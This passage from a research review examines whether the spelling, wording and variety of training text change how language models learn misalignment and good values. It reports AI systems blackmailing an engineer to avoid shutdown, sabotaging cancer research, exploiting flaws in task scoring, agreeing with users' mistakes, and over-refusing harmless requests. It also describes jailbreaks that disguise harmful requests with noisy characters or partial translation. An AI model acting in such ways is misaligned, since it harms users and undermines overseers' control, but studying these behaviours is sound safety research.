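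Some of that spread is probably chance. If single answers have a standard deviation of 40 points, an average of 30 answers has a standard error of about 7. The highest and lowest of 200 such averages would then typically differ by about 40 points even if the extra tokens had no effect.

Distance hardly predicted which additions would make the answers worse (correlations between −0.06 and −0.12), and it did little better for paraphrases of the questions. The researchers therefore fitted a direction *v* to the evil scores on the 822 ordinary prompts and used

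predicted score = (*x* − μ) · *v*,

where *x* is the original model's average internal vector over its answer to a question, and μ is now the matching average for the training data. These predictions had correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 with the effects of the random tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 with the effects of paraphrasing, so the effects were not all chance.

Knowing the direction in which an addition moves a question helps because distance alone doesn't show direction. Two additions can move a question equally far from the training data, one towards the kinds of question that bring out bad answers and the other away from them.

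### Longer answers and lasting cures

Changing the form of a text usually changes its length, and length alone can produce a false result. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back.

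The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. In the abstract, they report that rapid realignment largely disappeared too, but they also describe realignment soon after the lengths were matched. The loss of lasting protection is therefore the firmer finding. It comes from one model and mainly one subject, although they mention similar trends for medical advice.

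Rao and colleagues don't establish why length had this effect. Longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, so each safe example may have changed the model more. The model may also have learned to write long answers, which have more room for warnings.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) report in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that training on good answers about almost any subject brought misalignment close to zero in three models. This looks like a more durable cure, but they used 4,100 good examples each time, not 40, and didn't try to misalign the cured models again. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the one from the length-matched experiment.

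Within a single set of bad advice, the length of examples seems to matter little. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad advice about careers, cars or education, then removed some examples and trained again. Removing the longest or shortest examples had little or no distinctive effect. Choosing which examples to remove by estimating how each would change the model had more effect. Removing the most influential fifth of the career advice lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The most influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong.

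These results are compatible with the financial experiment. Answers within one set of bad advice are all about the same length, whereas Rao and colleagues' safe answers were systematically longer than their risky ones, so length varied with what the model was being taught.

Paulo and colleagues also found that an example's training loss was a poor predictor of how much misalignment it caused. This is evidence against the idea that unfamiliar text is harmful merely because it is hard to predict, but only mild evidence, because all the examples were in ordinary English, which is far more predictable than misspelled text.

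Length would be hard to control in an experiment on spelling. A misspelled answer has as many words as the clean one but usually more tokens, so an experimenter can't match both at once. Tsuji and colleagues' control, correctly spelled text split into as many tokens as the misspelled version, would help. If that text has the same effect as the misspelled text, the number of tokens is responsible rather than the spelling.

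### Task and topic

Rewriting medical advice as code changes the task as well as the format, because the model now has to write a program instead of advising someone. To separate topic from task, Askin and colleagues combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising a text and summarising one). They trained models on bad answers in one of the 12 combinations and tested them on all 12.

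Misbehaviour spread easily to new topics but less easily to new tasks. The choice of training task also mattered far more than the choice of topic. These are the average rates of misaligned answers across all 12 tests for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model:

| Training data grouped by | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| Task | Tutoring 62.7%, advice 52.3%, criticism 46.7%, summaries 24.2% |
| Topic | Finance 47.9%, medicine 46.1%, sport 45.5% |

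The figure for summaries may be low partly because the researchers accepted milder misaligned answers into the training data for that task. Models also misbehaved more on prompts that left more room for a fluent bad answer.

Askin and colleagues avoided both difficulties by training a small GPT-2 model from scratch on sequences of meaningless symbols. Each task was a rule for choosing which part of the sequence to repeat. Each rule had two versions, one of which they arbitrarily called misaligned. After ten training steps on the misaligned version of one task in one "topic", the model's rate of misaligned answers on that task rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five topics, including one almost unrelated to the training topic. On other tasks the rate rose by between about zero and 78 points, and it rose most on tasks that resembled the trained one. None of these answers has a harmful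 meaning, so a model can generalise in this pattern without an evil persona.

These results suggest that misbehaviour learned from misspelled text would spread widely, since misspelling a request for medical advice changes neither its topic nor its task. The recasting experiment probably overstates the effect of changing the spelling, because it also changed the task.

### Learning less and spreading less

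A model trained on misspelled bad advice might misbehave less on clean questions for two reasons. It may have learned the lesson less well, or it may have learned it equally well but confined it to misspelled text. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, offer a way to tell these apart. They trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one topic, varied the training settings, and compared how often each model showed the behaviour on the trained topic and on a new one. The two rates approximately followed

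Φ⁻¹(*p*new) = α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*trained),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve (16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes +1). The intercept α and slope β depend on the pair of topics.

The line explained about 90% or more of the variation for each of the 14 pairs of topics in their main comparison. Predicting a model left out of the fit was harder, with a median of 67% of the variation explained for unsafe answers and 94% for flattery.

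Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line relating misbehaviour on the trained topic to misbehaviour on a new one. These changes reduced misbehaviour on the new topic only by making the model learn less of it on the trained topic. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that models which fitted their bad training data more closely were generally more misaligned elsewhere, whatever the learning schedule. Training only the last three layers did change the line for unsafe answers. For models trained on medicine and tested on do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained. For flattery, the choice of layers made little difference.

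This exposes a weakness in the transfer ratio. Take an invented line with α = −1 and β = 0.8, and a model that never misbehaved before training:

| Bad answers in the trained form | Bad answers in the new form | Transfer ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 5% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 16% | 0.32 |
| 90% | 51% | 0.57 |

The ratio more than doubles just because the training is stronger. If this holds for form as it does for topic, transfer ratios can be compared fairly only between models that misbehave at similar rates in the form they were trained on.

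To test the effect of spelling, an experimenter could train several copies of a model on correctly spelled bad advice and several on misspelled bad advice, varying the amount of training in each group. The experimenter would then measure how often each copy gives bad answers on the trained topic, in the spelling it was trained on, and on a new topic, in clean prose. Suppose copies from the two groups give bad answers equally often on the trained topic. If they also do so on the new topic, misspelling only makes the bad advice harder to learn. If the copies trained on misspelled text give fewer bad answers on the new topic, misspelling also limits how far the behaviour spreads.

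### What distance predicts for misspelled text

Nobody appears to have measured the distance between clean prompts and misspelled training prompts in a model trained on harmful lessons, so what follows is inferred from the measurements above and from Lee and Lee's finding that typos shift a model's vectors in much the same direction.

Suppose that a distortion adds the same vector to every prompt, at right angles to the clean vectors, and that this shift is *s* times as long as a clean vector. If a clean question and the average clean training prompt have a cosine of *c*, then misspelling the training prompts gives

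distance from a clean question = 1 − *c* / √(1 + *s*²)

distance from a question in the same spelling = 1 − (*c* + *s*²) / (1 + *s*²).

The table uses *c* = 0.8 and guessed values of *s*.

| Training prompts | *s* | Distance from a clean question | Distance from a question in the same spelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A few typos | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Respelled by sound | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
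| Dense leetspeak | 1 | 0.43 | 0.10 |

A few typos hardly change the distances between the model's vectors for the training text and for clean questions, so misbehaviour learned from that text should spread to clean questions almost as far as it would from clean text. Misbehaviour learned from dense leetspeak should spread less to clean questions and more to other questions in leetspeak, including those on unrelated subjects. An unfamiliar cipher should be an extreme case, because the model's vectors would encode little except that the text is in cipher, so all questions in it would lie close together. However, the model would also learn less of the misbehaviour.

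It is harder to judge how large a shift dialect causes. Most of the words stay the same, but the Qwen model trained on bad medical advice in standard English misbehaved less on most questions in African American English. The shift may therefore be larger than the shared vocabulary suggests.

These predictions are least reliable for light typos. Distance predicted well for questions that differed in meaning but not for random tokens or paraphrases, and a typo is much more like a random token than a change of subject. For typos, experimenters would do better to use the fitted direction and to test many misspellings of each question, because a single misspelling could raise or lower the score by chance.

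The distance also depends only on the prompts. If a developer misspells the training answers but leaves the questions clean, μ stays the same, so this explanation predicts no change in how far the misbehaviour spreads. The persona explanation does predict a change if the misspellings suggest a particular sort of writer. Researchers could help decide between the two by training one copy of a model on bad advice with slang spellings only in the questions, and another copy with the same spellings only in the answers.

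## Whether the wording and variety of value-teaching text matter

Most of the training text discussed so far taught something bad or nothing about values. Developers mainly want to teach good values, and some now do so with large collections of documents written for that purpose. These collections vary in genre and wording, so they offer some evidence on whether teaching good values depends on how the documents are written.

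### Documents about well-behaved AI

In alignment mid-training, developers train a model on documents about how AI systems behave or ought to behave, near the end of pretraining and before teaching it to chat. They hope the model will learn how an AI assistant is expected to behave and act that way, even in situations that later training doesn't cover.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. In each test question, an AI is in a situation such as designing its own successor, and has a good and a bad option. For most of the questions, other language models wrote thousands of documents in which an AI faces a similar choice. These documents took the form of research papers, news stories, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots, and made up about 1% of the training text.

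| Extra documents | Bad choices on questions with matching documents | Bad choices on other questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The benefit remained after fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without the extra documents.

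OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging trial on a stronger model, similar to the company's o4-mini. One copy of the model trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens), a second trained on the same number of their documents about badly behaved AI, and a control copy trained on neither set. All three then learned to reason through mathematics and coding problems, with no safety training.

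On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked as expected, but the gaps between them were smaller. In most of the chat tests, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the control. On a test of sustained concern for human wellbeing, the copy trained on examples of badly behaved AI did best. In tests where the copies used tools to carry out tasks, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

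OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made AI misbehaviour more salient to the model, whatever the AI in the story did. If so, a model may learn the topic of such a document more readily than its moral. The reasoning training also tended to undo the harm from the bad examples.

### How easily later training overrides the documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. Some documents described AI dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others described dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew. A 110-billion-parameter model was trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter's rules and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later led to different choices, the model followed the charter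 90% of the time.

The researchers then repeated the example training after replacing 164 of the decisions (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, but still endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. A test of stated values would therefore have missed the change.

If one copy of a model is trained on clean documents and another on misspelled ones, the two could end up alike simply because later fine-tuning overrode the effects of both. An experimenter would need to test both copies before and after the fine-tuning.

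The documents about the charter also taught rules only weakly when no example decisions applied them. For two of the charter's seven clauses, which the examples never required, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

None of these three studies appears to have compared spellings, dialects or languages. Tice and colleagues trained only in English, and the documents varied mainly in genre. Researchers often add variety this way. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), for example, mixes encyclopedia entries, research notes, question-and-answer pages, plain web prose, novel excerpts and news articles.

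In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), researchers took a model that had learned compassion in mid-training, fine-tuned it on English text alone, and tested it on 84 compassion questions in other languages. Its score rose from 38.6% to 48.6% after training on coding exercises, but fell to 22.9% after training on the ordinary instructions in Dolly. Fine-tuning on English text can therefore weaken a value in other languages too, although there were too few questions to say much about any one language.

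### Claude's constitution as training text

Anthropic trains its model Claude partly on a constitution, which *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes as a detailed account of the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. The previous version focused on explicit principles and guardrails, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). The January 2026 version explains the reasons behind the values and relies more on judgement, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, calls a move away from a simple list. Because the new version changed both content and wording, comparing Claude before and after wouldn't isolate the effect of the wording.

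In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, then tested them in a scenario where an AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In other runs, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

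In one comparison, they changed the format but kept the content nearly the same, turning each document into a chat in which a user asks a question and the assistant answers with a lightly reworded version of the document. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better and made up fewer details, but did only slightly better on open questions about values. Format therefore seems to have affected what the models knew about the constitution more than the values they expressed.

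Kutasov and colleagues suspect that models learn facts mainly from documents and use chats to learn how an assistant talks. If so, training on a chat about unfamiliar facts might teach the model that assistants make things up.

Training text reduced misbehaviour more when it included ethical reasons. Examples of an assistant resisting temptation lowered the average rate of misbehaviour in three scenarios only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. In another set of training conversations, the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas. Training on these lowered the rate to about 1% if Claude had first revised the answers to fit the constitution, but only to 19% if it hadn't. The revision changed the substance of the advice as well as its wording, so these results mostly concern content.

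The name given to the AI also had an effect in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, where Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI wasn't called Claude. Its good behaviour depended partly on a single word, much as the misbehaviour in earlier experiments depended on a trigger.

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, kept the form of the training text constant and changed the values. They generated two sets of about 18,000 stories and advice conversations by nearly the same process, one based on Claude's constitution and the other on a handbook about careful work that contained no values. They trained a small add-on for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set. The constitution add-on made the model better at resisting attempts to get round its safeguards, and the handbook add-on made it worse.

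Some of those attempts disguised the request with noisy characters, odd symbols, partial translation or code formatting. The add-ons had not been trained on any harmful or disguised requests. This is fairly good evidence that values taught in clean prose can carry over to distorted text, at least in a small model.

Lowet and Kurzeja also subtracted one add-on from the other:

effect of the values ≈ change from the constitution text − change from the handbook text.

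The subtraction removes much of what both sets teach, such as tone and format. Against attackers who adapt over several messages, the constitution add-on raised the model's defence success rate by about 15 points, and the subtracted version raised it by about 30. However, the subtracted version also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 points. A spelling experiment could likewise subtract the change caused by misspelled text about neutral facts from the change caused by misspelled text about values.

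### One set of rules in four wordings

Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Creed*, came closer to changing only the wording. A teacher model responded to the same harmful requests under different instructions, and Zhang trained three small models on its responses. Each training set had 100 refusals and 30 harmless examples.

The "rules" version came from twelve plain safety rules. For the "creed" version, the teacher followed the same rules, presented as the commandments of an invented saint. A variant replaced 20 of the harmless examples with the assistant's reflections on its own nature. The "direct" version kept the creed's commitments but dropped the religion and all talk of identity. For example, when a user with heart problems asks how many energy drinks to have in a day, the assistant cites its conscience in the creed answer but quickly raises the medical risk in the direct one.

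The table shows the percentage of 320 test requests that each model refused.

| Training answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.8 | 59.4 | 50.9 |
| Rules | 64.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| Creed | 67.8 | 62.8 | 57.5 |
| Creed with reflections | 63.7 | 63.4 | 54.1 |
| Direct | 74.4 | 74.1 | 76.9 |

All four versions increased refusals, but by very different amounts. The creed did slightly better than the plain rules, and the difference was significant for Llama and Gemma. The direct version did best with every model, and it again did much better than the creed when Llama was trained two more times on each.

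The direct answers were also shorter and more decisive, so the removal of religious language may not explain their advantage. The advantage also depended on the kind of request. On Qwen, the direct version produced 36 more refusals than the creed did, and 26 of them were refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. On Llama, none of the gain came from copyright requests. Some of the Gemma responses counted as copyright refusals were confused requests for the user to supply the text.

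Zhang argues that steady scores on two knowledge tests rule out excessive refusal, but multiple-choice tests like these would hardly detect a model that had begun to refuse harmless requests. The results are good evidence that the way a refusal is written can change how much a model learns from it, but weaker evidence about spelling, since a typo doesn't make a refusal shorter or more decisive.

### What a choice of words reveals

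In *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing*, the blogger guive argues that a statement of values also conveys the social setting it comes from. A model that learns to care about "human flourishing" also learns that it belongs among people who use that phrase, rather than people who would say "the improvement of mankind". On this view, a model can infer a whole background from vocabulary because traits with no logical connection, such as political views and taste in coffee, go together in human society.

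The evidence is mostly anecdotal. Claude tends to name *The Remains of the Day* among its favourite books, and it repeatedly suggested a particular Berkeley café as the setting for a scene. guive describes these as the tastes of an idealised liberal knowledge worker from Berkeley, which Anthropic probably never set out to teach. But Claude's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and its tastes could also come from the people or models that judged its answers in training.

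guive also ran a small test after xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in July 2025. Grok's instructions at the time called it "maximally based", a term of praise in right-wing internet culture. An ordinary pretrained Llama model, given those instructions and some sample dialogues, produced similar answers. However, the dialogues came from replies to a request for politically incorrect facts, so the content may have mattered more than the vocabulary. The test also changed only the prompt, without any training. A reader objected that the names in it resembled Grok and xAI, and with different names the behaviour was harder to reproduce.

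The experiment with old bird names is better support, because it involved training and changed a model's answers on unrelated subjects. The argument could also be tested with correctly spelled text. An experimenter could train one copy of a model on a statement of values in American spelling and another on the same statement in British spelling, then ask both about food, sport and politics. If the second copy gave more British answers, correct spelling alone would have conveyed a social setting.

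### One lesson in many forms

If a model may tie a lesson to the form in which it learned it, an obvious remedy is to teach the lesson in several forms. The toy model of triggers shows why this could work. Suppose that the training text comes in *n* equally common forms, each with its own adjustable number *w*, while *b* affects all text. Every example pushes *b* up, but only one example in *n* pushes up any particular *w*, so *b* grows *n* times as fast. If training again stops when *b* + *w* = 8, then

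*b* = 8*n* / (*n* + 1).

With the same starting point of −6, a model that shows the taught behaviour 88% of the time in the trained forms would show it in a new form at these rates:

| Number of forms in training | Taught behaviour in a new form |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 12% |
| 2 | 34% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 10 | 78% |

The calculation assumes the forms are unrelated, so it overstates how well the remedy works. Typos shift a model's vectors in similar directions, so ten kinds of typo may add only about as much variety as two unrelated forms. A mix of clean prose, leetspeak and dialect would probably add more.

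The experiments mostly fit this picture. Refusals learned in one invented writing scheme mostly did not carry over to others, while 50 refusals in a matching style protected models training on poems. Kutasov and colleagues also found that variety around a request can help. They left the users' harmful requests unchanged but added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. The model then improved somewhat faster on tests of misbehaviour, but some of the new instructions contained excuses for helping, so the content had changed as well as the form.

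Baines and colleagues presented the choice of ship crews in 100 layouts, including memos, letters, tables and telegrams, and reserved ten of them for testing. The charter guided the model's choices in those ten layouts even though its example decisions hadn't included them. Training a copy on only one layout would show how much of this was due to the variety of layouts.

### Consistency training and its risks

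Consistency training goes further and makes agreement between forms the goal of training itself. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general objective as

loss = E[*d*(*f*(*x*, τ₁), *f*(*x*, τ₂))].

Here *x* is a request, τ₁ and τ₂ are two versions of it, such as clean and misspelled, and *f* is the model's answer or its internal vectors. *d* measures how much the two results differ, and E averages over requests and versions. Training lowers the loss by making the results more alike.

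The formula doesn't account for whether an answer is good. Suppose a model gives bad answers to 2% of clean requests and 30% of misspelled ones. Training it to answer misspelled requests as it answers clean ones should bring both rates to about 2%. Training it to answer clean requests as it answers misspelled ones would make the loss equally low, but should bring both rates to about 30%.

Africa and Mani tested seven methods on 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The table shows the share of runs in which consistency training reduced the misbehavior. It also shows the average change, in percentage points, for two methods that pair a plain prompt with an altered one, as a spelling experiment would.

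| Problem | Runs with a reduction | Matching internal vectors | Matching answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on accidental cues | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Agreeing with users' mistakes | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The models that agreed with users' mistakes often did so on the plain prompts too, so training used those bad answers as targets for the altered prompts. Earlier researchers who started with well-behaved models found that the same two methods reduced such agreement. In the later study, consistency training increased agreement with mistakes by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without chat training but had almost no effect in the chat versions.

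The result for accidental cues is the most relevant to spelling. These models had learned to link certain words in restaurant reviews, such as "ambiance", with particular ratings. Consistency training is meant to break such links, but it had no reliable effect. It also raised a score for complying with harmful requests in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113 on a 0-to-1 scale.

Part of the benefit for the other problems came from retraining a model on its own answers, without training it to be consistent. A developer who wants a model's values not to depend on spelling should therefore check how the model behaves on the form of text that supplies the target answers, and test its refusals again after training.

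### Varying how users write

In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) generated about 743,000 fictional users, each with a background and typing habits, including typos, missing capitals, abbreviations and switches between languages. A model then rewrote the users' side of existing conversations in these styles while trying to keep each request the same. The resulting training set has about 1.24 million conversations in 85 languages, with new answers written to suit each user.

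To test the effect on training, they fine-tuned Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model, on four versions of the same 79,817 conversations. The table shows how often the trained models followed precise instructions, such as a length limit, averaged over three runs.

| Users' messages | Assistant's answers | Instructions followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Original | 67.9% |
| Original | Newly generated | 65.1% |
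| Restyled | Original | 64.1% |
| Restyled | Written for the restyled user | 69.7% |

The version with restyled messages and original answers is closest to teaching one lesson in many forms, and it did worst. Damaged instructions had done little harm in Alajrami and colleagues' study, so varying the messages is not necessarily harmful in itself. The original answers may have fitted the restyled messages less well, because about a quarter of those messages added, dropped or changed a detail of the request.

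Doan and colleagues also gave the models prompts with typos, missing punctuation, abbreviations and other noise. None of the four training sets measurably changed how much accuracy the models lost. More than half of the full collection started from real users' messages, which are already untidy, so restyling may have added little that the model hadn't seen. Rewriting the prompts in the voice of a fictional user reduced all four models' performance more than the mechanical noise did.

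The fine-tuning tests covered knowledge, mathematics, coding, instruction following and reply style, but not safety. They therefore don't show whether the varied messages made refusals or other values more stable.

Training on the new conversations also made the model adapt more to how users write. The correlation between the formality of a user's message and that of the reply was 0.46, compared with 0.38 after training on the original conversations, and the model copied users' emoji much more. The content of its replies was about as stable as before. This adaptation is pleasant in a chatbot, but it teaches the model to let a user's style affect its answers. If developers don't want style to affect the model's values, the training answers can vary in tone but should contain the same facts, warnings and refusals for every user.
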